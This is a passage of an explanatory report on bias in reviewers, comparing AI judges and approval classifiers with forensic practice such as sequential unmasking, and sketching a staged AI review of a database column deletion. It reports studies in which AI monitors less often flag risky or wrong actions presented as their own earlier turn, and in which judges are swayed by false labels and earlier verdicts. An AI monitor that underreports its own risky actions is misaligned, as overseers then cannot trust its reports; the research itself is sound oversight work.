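| Remedy | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right | Change in right verdicts per 1,000 |
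|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −60 |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | −8 |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% | −73 |
| Guidelines | 8% | 13% | −28 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −48 |

Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies that prevented the most harm also removed the most benefit. The warning cut harmful flips by 13 percentage points and helpful ones by 18. But right verdicts were three times as common as wrong ones, so the warning still prevented far more mistakes than it caused. Requiring the judge to cite evidence was worse than no remedy, because it prevented few harmful flips and many helpful ones. These figures are probably optimistic, since the researchers knew what kind of note they were defending against when they wrote the warning and the guidelines.

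Hiding the note would have been better than any of the remedies in this test, because the change in the last column would then be zero. But the researchers always made the note contradict the judge, so the note was right only when the judge was wrong, about a quarter of the time. A real earlier reviewer should be right more often.

To see how much better it would need to be, suppose an earlier reviewer is right a share q of the time, whether or not the present judge is, and suppose a note that agrees with the judge changes nothing. Without a remedy, a note that is always right would correct 75 of the 250 wrong verdicts, and one that is always wrong would spoil 135 of the 750 right ones. The expected change per 1,000 items is therefore

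75q − 135(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is above 64%. With the one-line warning, the numbers are 30 and 37.5, and the note helps once q is above 56%. If the earlier reviewer is right 60% of the time, the note costs nine right verdicts without the warning and gains three with it. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the note gains 54 without the warning and only 23 with it.

The better the earlier reviewer, the more a company loses by hiding its verdicts or telling the judge to distrust them. None of the four remedies included how often the earlier reviewer had been right, which Sonnet needed to weigh the note properly. Assuming that the two reviewers err independently also favors showing the note. If both rely on the same faulty tests, the earlier reviewer will tend to agree with the judge where the judge is wrong.

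Brown and colleagues recommend calibrating judges rather than hiding earlier verdicts from them. A judge should accept an earlier verdict only as far as its own investigation confirms it. They haven't found a way to make judges do this reliably.

### Reviewing in the session that produced the work

An AI model can review its own work in the same conversation that produced it. It then sees the user's request, its own reasoning and, in effect, a favorable earlier verdict, since it has just presented the work as finished. In a fresh session, it sees only what someone chooses to copy over.

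In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models more often failed to report a risky or incorrect action when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. The models judged how risky or correct actions were in four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. Telling a model that it had produced the action didn't by itself have this effect, so the position of the work in the conversation seems to matter more than a label about its author. If a company tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples and then deploys it to judge actions it has just taken, the monitor will look more reliable in the test than it is in use.

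Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, measured how many errors a model finds with different amounts of context. The experiment used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, all in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each had five planted errors, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, for a total of 150. Opus 4.6 then reviewed each piece in four ways, three times each:

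- in a fresh session, with only the work itself
- in the session that had produced the work
- in a fresh session, with the work and the original request
- in the session that had produced the work, as a second review after the first

Song scored the reviews by *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's reported problems that match a planted error, and *recall* is the share of the planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

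F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When there are five planted errors, a reviewer that reports four problems, one of which is a planted error, has a precision of 25%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 22%. A reviewer that lists 50 problems and catches all five errors has perfect recall, but its precision is 10% and its F1 only 18%. A reviewer therefore can't get a good F1 by complaining about everything or by reporting only the one error it is sure of. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column below isn't exactly what the formula gives for the other two columns.

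| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work only, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The producing session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The producing session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session with only the work beat all three alternatives. Song had tested only the first of the three rounds, in which that condition scored 37.2%. In the next two rounds it scored 25.0% and 23.7%. A review in the producing session did best in the second round, and a fresh session with the request did best in the third.

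Song's revised version withdrew the claim for two of the three comparisons. Averaged over the rounds, the lead over a single review in the producing session could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and the lead over a fresh session with the request just missed significance (p = 0.057). Only the lead over a second review in the same session was significant (p = 0.004). The revision also dropped one round of reviews from the producing session because Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them. In that round's records, 92% of the listed problems appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. With that round included, all three leads would have been significant, so the first version's conclusion depended partly on the least trustworthy data.

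The remaining finding is that a second look in the same session is worse than a look in a fresh one, but language could also explain this. The reviews in the producing session were in Korean, while most of those in fresh sessions were in English, and Opus may reason better in English. However, the program that matched reported problems to planted errors compared their wording with Korean descriptions, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

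*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later paper that uses the same data, describes further problems with the matching. A reported error on the same line as a planted one counted as a match even if it was about something else. Reporting a real flaw that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.

A more basic limitation is that Opus planted the errors in separate sessions, after it had written the originals. A reviewer in the producing session therefore wasn't looking at its own mistakes, so the experiment can't show how strongly a model defends a mistake it has made and justified. Khullar and colleagues came closer to testing this, although they measured judgments of risk and correctness, not the number of errors found.

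The experiment is also a poor guide to whether a reviewer should see the user's request. In the later paper, Song had three other models review the same work with and without the request. Withholding it raised F1 from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left GPT-5.4 almost unchanged at about 32%. Song didn't test whether the differences were due to chance. A reviewer can spot a wrong date or a contradiction without knowing what the user asked for, so the request added little. But an approver needs the request to tell whether the user wanted the fax column deleted, as Anthropic's test of its classifier showed.

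### The same model or a different one

A fresh session changes what a reviewer has read, but the same model keeps the same knowledge and habits. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared a model's reviews of its own work with other models' reviews of the same work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer then saw the problem and the solution, but not the conversation that had produced it, and accepted or rejected the answer. If the reviewer rejected it, Flash-Lite read the criticism and had one chance to revise.

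| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 52 |

Flash-Lite had the highest recall when it reviewed its own answers, with a false-negative rate of 15%, but its false-positive rate was 35%. GPT-OSS-20B had rates of 44% and 2%. Of the 28 answers GPT-OSS-20B rejected, 27 were wrong, compared with 41 of the 59 that Flash-Lite rejected. The gain of six right answers from self-review could be chance. The gain of 12 from GPT-OSS-20B's review is very unlikely to be, but Tanveer doesn't claim that it beat self-review on final accuracy, because that difference wasn't significant.

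Flash-Lite was too harsh when given its own answers to review, so these results don't fit the idea that models always go easy on their own work. The harshness did little damage only because Flash-Lite mostly ignored its own criticism. It wrongly rejected 18 right answers, but after reading the criticism it kept 15 of them unchanged and changed the other three to wrong ones. An agent can't ignore an approval classifier that blocks its command, so a reviewer this harsh in that role would stop about a third of the good work.

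The study is a small pilot with one model as the proposer, and some of its procedures may have affected the comparison. To stay within a provider's limits, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Tanveer also counted the 16% of GPT-OSS-20B's reviews that were cut off as acceptances. Counting them this way made GPT-OSS-20B miss more wrong answers than it otherwise might have, and may also have made it look more accurate on right ones.

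The results for code are different. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 medium and hard programming problems from after the training cutoffs of both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program. A reviewer then saw the problem and the program, but could not run any code, and returned either the same program or a corrected one. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

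| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 and broke six. Claude fixed three of its own and broke three. Whether review by the other model helped depended on which model was reviewing, because the two differed in skill at this task. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13, while Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's and broke five. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's programs still gave no better results than having Claude write the programs itself, and it cost about twice as much per problem ($0.44 against $0.23).

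The reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment could rewrite the programs, so they could do damage that an approver can't. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effects of each model's rewrites than of how well the model would have judged the programs. Its clearest lesson for an approver is that a different model isn't automatically a better check on the work.

A different model can still notice different things. In Song's later experiment, two fresh-session reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. Much of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't significant. The 85 also came from the best of Opus's three rounds, in which it found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two.

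The overlap between reviews measures their independence more directly. Song divided the number of errors that both reviews in a pair found by the number that at least one of them found. This overlap averaged 52% for two fresh-session reviews by Opus and was 60% for a fresh-session review and one from the producing session, so changing the session didn't noticeably change which errors Opus found. The overlap was 46% between Opus and GPT-5.4 and 37% between Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it can also be lower because one reviewer found fewer errors.

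The advantage also depended on the kind of work. On code, Opus in a fresh session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (40.7% against 37.2%). On tutorials, the other models scored higher in all six of their conditions, with or without the request, than Opus did in any of its four, and GPT-5.4 reached 42.1% against 24.5% for Opus in a fresh session. About 9% of the other models' false alarms came from gaps in what the reviewing model knew, most often a claim that some feature or tool didn't exist. Similarly, a reviewer of database changes that doesn't know a recent feature of the company's database might reject a command that uses it.

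## Releasing information in stages

The experiments on authors' names, patients' histories and earlier verdicts mostly compared evaluators who had a piece of information with evaluators who never got it. Evaluators can also get the information after writing down a first judgment. Forensic scientists have developed several ways to do this, because fingerprint and DNA examiners often need facts that also point toward the answer the police expect.

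The best-known example of the danger is the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a briefing from a forensic research center at Iowa State University, describes how FBI analysts wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint linked to the Madrid train bombings was his. Mayfield was a Muslim, and the FBI had him on a watch list because he had represented someone accused of terrorist activities, which may have made the match easier to believe. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official inquiry found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's print can go back to a smudged one and find the details she expects. Partly because of that finding, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to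 the suspect.

### One person who knows the case and another who examines the evidence

The simplest remedy divides the work between two people. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018), which summarizes a research project for the US National Institute of Justice, describes a *case manager*, who knows everything about the case, and an examiner, who gets only what a particular task requires. The manager talks to the police, decides which items to test, and writes the examiner's assignment. After a burglary, the assignment might be to compare a print from a drinking glass with a print on a card. It would mention the glass but not that the man whose print is on the card has confessed. The examiner reports back, and the manager combines the result with what else is known about the case.

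The arrangement fails if the manager reveals information meant to be withheld from the analyst, even just by writing "please confirm the match" in a covering note. To prevent this, *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), a letter by eleven scientists and legal scholars, suggests an information firewall between managers and analysts.

Thompson's team interviewed 56 laboratory directors and section heads at 11 agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Some managers dismissed a procedure as impractical when another laboratory was already using it. In some disciplines, controlling what examiners saw had sped up the work, because they no longer spent time on details irrelevant to their task. These are managers' impressions, and Thompson gives no measurement of whether examiners with case managers made fewer mistakes.

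The project helped to survey the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors, and 174 of its 488 members replied. Most saw bias from context as a potential problem, but they disagreed about the remedy, and most laboratories hadn't yet introduced any procedure of this kind.

### Examining the trace before the suspect's sample

A case manager can keep a confession from the examiner but can't withhold the suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile, because the examiner has to compare it with the evidence. The manager can only control when the examiner sees it. *Sequential unmasking* uses that control by having the examiner record a judgment before anybody reveals more.

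Krane and colleagues set out the procedure for DNA. At each place in the genome that a laboratory tests, a person normally has at most two variants, called *alleles*. A sample from a crime scene may be old, tiny or a mixture from several people, so the analyst has to decide which faint signals are real. She works in this order:

1. She lists the alleles in the crime-scene sample, estimates how many people contributed to it, and judges how likely the test was to miss some of their alleles.
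2. She records which alleles would count a person in as a possible contributor and which would rule a person out.
3. She sees the profile of anybody whose DNA was bound to be there, such as the victim, works out what a stranger must have contributed, and records her criteria again.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people who meet those criteria are in the population.
5. Only now does she compare the suspect's profile with what she has written.

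Suppose the victim has alleles 12 and 14 at one location in the DNA, and the sample contains 12, 14, a clear 16 and a faint blip at 18 that may be noise. An analyst who knows that the suspect has 16 and 18 will be inclined to accept the blip. If the suspect had two copies of 16, she would be inclined to dismiss it, so she would find a match either way. Her choice also changes the statistics. If the blip is real and one stranger left the DNA, that person must have 16 and 18, which might be true of 1 person in 50. If the blip is doubtful, the stranger could be anybody with a 16, which might be 1 person in 5. By accepting a doubtful blip because the suspect has an 18, she makes the evidence look ten times as strong as it is.

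Under the 2008 procedure, the analyst may revise her first reading after she sees the suspect's profile, provided she documents the change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, consider this too loose, since documentation makes a biased change visible without preventing it. Their *linear sequential unmasking* requires the examiner to record how confident she is in her first reading, and it limits what she can change later. They suggest that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first reading but not delete from it. It could also tie the limit to confidence, so that an examiner can revise a tentative reading fairly freely, but a confident one only after another examiner has reviewed it blind, or not at all.

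Recorded confidence is also useful before the comparison starts. If an examiner marks most of a smudged print as doubtful, the laboratory can have several people assess it independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study of fingerprint examiners in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the reference print.

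All of these limits have drawbacks. A cap on changes blocks genuine corrections as readily as biased changes, and Dror and colleagues accept that the reference sample can alert an examiner to something she overlooked. The rule against deletions stops her from dropping a detail that doesn't fit the suspect, but it lets her add details that do, which is the temptation in the DNA example. An examiner who knows that confident readings are hard to change also has a reason to call everything tentative.

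Late information may also help less. In the experiment with children's X-rays, the patient's history clearly helped readers only when they got it before looking at the images. So sequential unmasking seems best suited to information that suggests the answer, like a suspect's DNA profile, and poorly suited to information that guides where the evaluator looks.

### Putting the rest in order

Linear sequential unmasking was made for comparing two samples, but many experts, such as pathologists and detectives, have no reference sample to hold back. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, start from the finding that people can reach different decisions when they get the same information in a different order, and they extend the method to expert decisions in general. The expert begins with the evidence itself. Three criteria then determine the order of everything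 else:

- *biasing power*, or how strongly an item pushes the expert toward a particular conclusion
- *objectivity*, or how far different experts would take the item to mean the same thing
- *relevance*, or how essential the item is to the task

The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a forensic pathologist examines the body before considering anything else. A detective would watch the camera recordings before reading the eyewitness statements.

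CSAFE's briefing describes a worksheet for doing this routinely. The user writes down the item and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and describes how to limit any harm it could do. But the briefing gives no rule for combining the ratings, and the criteria can conflict. A suspect's fingerprint is highly relevant, which is a reason to show it early, but it is also highly biasing, which is a reason to show it late.

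An analyst who fills in the worksheet herself must read an item to rate it, and by then she knows what the police think. CSAFE would ideally have someone sort the information before it reaches her, but considers the worksheet effective at any point, partly because it makes analysts aware of what might be influencing them. Being aware of an influence is weaker protection than never seeing the information. When researchers tested whether a better order of case information would reduce bias in criminal risk assessments, the bias persisted.

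### A second examiner who hasn't heard the story

Sometimes the first examiner can't avoid the context, perhaps because she collected the evidence herself. The laboratory can then have a second examiner, who knows neither the context nor her conclusions, repeat her key judgments. This differs from ordinary double-checking, in which the second person often knows what the first one concluded and can simply agree.

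If the two disagree, the laboratory knows that something is wrong but not what. An experiment by Thompson's team suggests that even unbiased examiners could easily disagree when the evidence is ambiguous. The team gave 46 bloodstain examiners from five countries 12 patterns that a New Zealand laboratory had made, so the researchers knew how the blood had got there. For each pattern, the examiners weighed the true explanation against a plausible false one, and they had a "surprising degree of difficulty" telling them apart.

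In the same experiment, other scientific findings and information from the investigation influenced the examiners, but a colleague's reported opinion didn't. The AI judges that Brown and colleagues tested deferred much more readily to an invented expert. The comparison is loose, since the tasks had little in common and Thompson's summary gives no figures for the size of the human effects.

The project also led New Zealand's government forensic laboratory, ESR, to adopt a procedure for bloodstain evidence that includes an independent check, initially for a trial period. Thompson calls the trial successful and reports that the laboratory was looking to extend the procedure to other disciplines. But the trial tested whether the laboratory could work this way, not whether its conclusions became more accurate. Thompson also reports no experiment comparing case managers, sequential unmasking and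 blinded re-examination.

### Whether it is blinding, and who decides what is relevant

Critics have objected to the lack of evidence from the beginning. In response to the 2008 letter on sequential unmasking, the biologist Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased against suspects, so nobody would know whether the new procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that the tendency to see what one expects is so general that assuming DNA analysts were immune would be "an unwarranted leap of faith". Brent Ostrum then read the studies they had cited. Several tested only students. Two tested qualified fingerprint experts, but only five in one study and six in the other, and the context mostly pushed those experts toward ruling a suspect out, not toward a false match.

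Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2017), in *Diagnosing Crime and Diagnosing Disease*, reviewed research on bias in forensic science and medicine and concluded that no single method of reducing it worked well everywhere. They recommended studying errors within each specialty and communicating uncertainty better. In a commentary on their article, Nicola Osborne (2017), who worked on Thompson's project, objected that they had treated linear sequential unmasking as just another name for blinding. Osborne agreed that the method temporarily blinds examiners to the reference sample, but noted that it also requires them to work from the evidence to the suspect and to document the trace before they go on.

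Linear sequential unmasking therefore includes temporary blinding, to which it adds the order and the record. An experiment in which examiners did worse because they were never told the context is evidence against permanent blinding, but it is hardly evidence against telling them an hour later.

Osborne also disputed Lockhart and Satya-Murti's description of three earlier experiments as having "mixed results". Context had made people more likely to declare a match between fingerprints but not between bitemarks. The difference doesn't make either finding doubtful, but it does mean a laboratory can't assume every discipline needs the same protection.

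All these procedures require somebody to separate relevant from irrelevant information, and examiners don't agree on which is which. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, surveyed analysts from several disciplines and found no consensus. They concluded that a discipline has to settle the question before it can properly control what its examiners see. Thompson found the same disagreement among bloodstain analysts. Some thought their interpretation should follow from the pattern alone, while others wanted to include witness statements and pathology reports. He traces this to a disagreement about whether the job is to say how the blood got onto the wall or what happened in the room. His team recommended that laboratories keep the two conclusions separate, so a reader can tell which one is based on the pattern.

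The definition from the National Commission on Forensic Science, which Thompson helped to draft, would take the choice away from individual examiners. Curley and colleagues argued in a review that relying on task-irrelevant information isn't necessarily an error and may sometimes help an examiner. Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, replied that they had never properly defined "task-irrelevant". Under the Commission's definition, any fact that helps the examiner interpret the physical evidence counts as task-relevant.

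A post on a forensic science law blog, *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), raises a harder objection. Statisticians often accept a biased estimator because its estimates tend to land closer to the truth. By the same reasoning, if hearing about confessions made fingerprint examiners right more often, that would be a reason to tell them. The best answer is that the court hears about the confession anyway, so an examiner who lets it tip a doubtful print into a match gives the jury the same evidence twice. A radiologist does the same when she lets a mammogram the doctor has already seen sway her report. The case for using the confession would be stronger if the examiner's report were all anyone read.

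### Grading the science before the team

Peer review can use the same order. Nakamura and colleagues suggested that reviewers of NIH grants could judge the science before learning who proposed it, and NASA already does this in many of its grant programs. Applicants submit an anonymized proposal and a separate document about the team's expertise and resources. Reviewers grade the science first. They then read the second document, normally only for proposals with a realistic chance of funding, and judge whether the team can carry out the work.

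The order makes sense because who proposes an observation affects whether it will get made, but not whether it is worth making. Weak proposals never reach the second stage, so a team's fame can't get one accepted.

The institute that runs the Hubble Space Telescope introduced this kind of anonymous review for observing time in 2018. In the first round, proposals led by women succeeded slightly more often than those led by men, the reverse of the usual pattern. One round could differ from earlier ones for many reasons, and the result is evidence about hiding names, not about revealing the team's expertise afterward.

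### AI judges that write down the evidence first

With AI judges, researchers can test a change in procedure on thousands of cases. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare pairs of summaries of the same document: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B. In most of the tests, one LLM had written both summaries, and they said the same things in different words. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers then varied the labels while the texts stayed the same:

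- *Blind*: no labels.
- *True*: one summary carries the label of an LLM, and the other that of an older program that summarizes by extracting sentences.
- *Flip*: the labels are the wrong way round.
- *Placebo*: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that mean nothing.
- *Reveal-after*: the judge decides with the flipped labels and then sees the true ones.

"True" is a loose name when an LLM wrote both summaries, because one of the labels has to be false. But having an LLM write both makes the test cleaner, since any preference must come from something other than quality. The table shows results for judges that gave a verdict first and explained it afterward. "Summary A" is the one labeled as LLM-written in the True condition.

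| | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose summary A, blind | 54% | 47% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Chose summary A, true labels | 100% | 86% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Chose summary A, flipped labels | 80% | 76% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Chose summary A, placebo badges | 96% | 68% | 100% | 23% | 92% |
| Changed the verdict after the reveal | 85% | 78% | 76% | 83% | 82% |

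Without labels, the judges chose roughly at random and never declared a tie, although the instructions allowed it. With labels, three of the five chose summary A every time. Meaningless badges had nearly as much effect, but they moved Qwen in the opposite direction.

The results with flipped labels are hard to interpret. A judge that favored whichever summary was labeled as an LLM's should have switched to summary B, but all five judges still mostly chose A. Tapwal and colleagues also define the favored side one way in the main text and the other way in the appendix. By their summary score, the direct judges hardly moved toward the false label, but in the raw counts they moved 26 to 49 percentage points toward summary A. These results therefore can't establish how much a false label misleads a judge.

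Mistral chose summary A in all 1,000 cases with the flipped labels and in all 1,000 with the true ones, yet it changed its verdict 76% of the time when it saw the flipped labels and was then given the true ones. Perhaps the correction itself prompted the change.

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, resembles the forensic record. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and cites the exact passages that support them, without giving a score or a verdict. The judge cannot change the notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and the total determines the verdict. The judge's explanation may refer only to the notes.

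With this procedure, the judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons, and no label or badge changed any judge's share of ties by more than 1.4 points. After the reveal, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts. In a simpler remedy, the judge considered the same four criteria before deciding but didn't have to finish its notes first. This helped the judges recognize equal summaries only when there were no labels. They declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases when blind but in only 8% to 22% when they saw the true labels.

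It is less clear how much the locked notes improve judgment. The pairs were so similar that a judge that always answered "tie" would be right nearly every time, so these results can't establish that the judge would still notice a real difference. Whole-number scores also make ties likely.

The remedy also isn't sequential unmasking. The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print includes the labels from the start, so the judge has them while it writes its notes. In the reveal-after test, the judge starts with a false label, whereas a forensic examiner would start with none. The closest equivalent of the forensic procedure, a blind verdict followed by the true label, was not one of the five conditions.

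Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summaries, reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and didn't measure the extra cost. The five models they tested have seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies would choose as reviewers. Requiring a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to cite evidence did little to protect it from false notes, but Sonnet didn't have to finish citing evidence before forming a view.

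### The fax column in stages

Here is how a staged review of the command that deletes `fax_number` might go. The details are invented, and nobody has tested this procedure.

An ordinary program acts as the case manager. It has the command, the user's request, the test results, the proposer's name, explanation and record, and the earlier reviewer's verdict. It can also search the company's code and database. The reviewer is an AI model with the same search tools.

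| Stage | What the program releases | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The command, the user's request, the company's rules, the output of the test run, a list of the code and database views that mention `fax_number`, and whether one model wrote both the change and the tests | A verdict, its confidence and the evidence for it |
| 2 | Factual claims from the proposer's explanation and findings from earlier reviews, without their conclusions | A second verdict, with a new piece of evidence for any change |
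| 3 | The proposer's name and record, to the person who audits the reviews | Nothing, since the verdict is final |

The only reversed change on the proposer's record was also a column deletion, and it broke a database view. Knowing this helps the reviewer decide where to look, so the reviewer should learn it early, as the X-ray experiment suggests. The program can include it in the company's rules as "check the database views", without mentioning who made the mistake.

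In the first stage, the reviewer finds that all tests pass but none touches the customer table. The list has one entry, a view called `customer_export`. Nothing in the code uses it, but somebody may run it by hand. The reviewer records a rejection with 60% confidence.

In the second stage, the program passes on the claim that no code has read the column since March. It omits "so deleting it is safe", and also "Looks fine to me", which contains no finding. The reviewer checks the claim against the database's query log. The claim is true, but the log goes back only to March, so it would not show a report that somebody runs every January. The reviewer keeps its rejection, raises its confidence to 85% and asks the user whether anybody still needs the export. If the log had covered three years, the same claim would have been good evidence, and the reviewer could have changed its verdict by citing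 it. For a rejection made with high confidence, the program would also ask for a blind review in a fresh session before accepting the new verdict.

Suppose the company reviews 1,000 changes. A single-stage review takes 1,000 model calls, and sending every change through both stages takes 2,000. The program could end the review after stage 1 when the reviewer confidently approves and no earlier review contains a finding. If that happens 700 times, the other 300 changes need a second call, and perhaps 30 of those need a third in a fresh session, for a total of 1,330 calls. Stopping early loses little here, because those 700 reviews miss only the proposer's argument for changes the reviewer has already approved. If each call takes 40 seconds, including searches, most changes wait no longer than in a single-stage review, but the rest wait 80 seconds or two minutes.

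The second stage can also introduce errors, because it mostly concerns changes that the reviewer was about to reject, and the new material comes largely from a proposer trying to get them approved.

Separating a claim from a conclusion takes some understanding of language, so the program would probably use another model for the redaction. That model might leave in an endorsement, as in "no code has read this column since March, as the team confirmed", or drop a qualification such as "apart from the January export". If it makes a mistake in 2% of the 300 second-stage reviews, six reviewers will work from a distorted claim. The company could avoid this by having proposers submit each claim on a form, along with the command that checks it.

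Names can also leak, because the project's log and code comments may contain them. The program has to remove them from every search result as well as from the prompt. If it misses the name in 2% of 1,000 reviews, 20 reviewers see it. The name of a model that tends to sign its comments would leak more often than the others. Sometimes the program will hide a name that the reviewer needs. Google's engineers had a button to reveal the name, and an AI reviewer could have a similar way to request withheld facts.

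The extra calls give the company a verdict from before and after each release of information. It can count how often the proposer's claims changed the reviewer's verdict, and check whether the changes approved as a result later had to be undone. It can't check rejections this way, because nobody finds out whether a column that stayed in the database could have been deleted safely.
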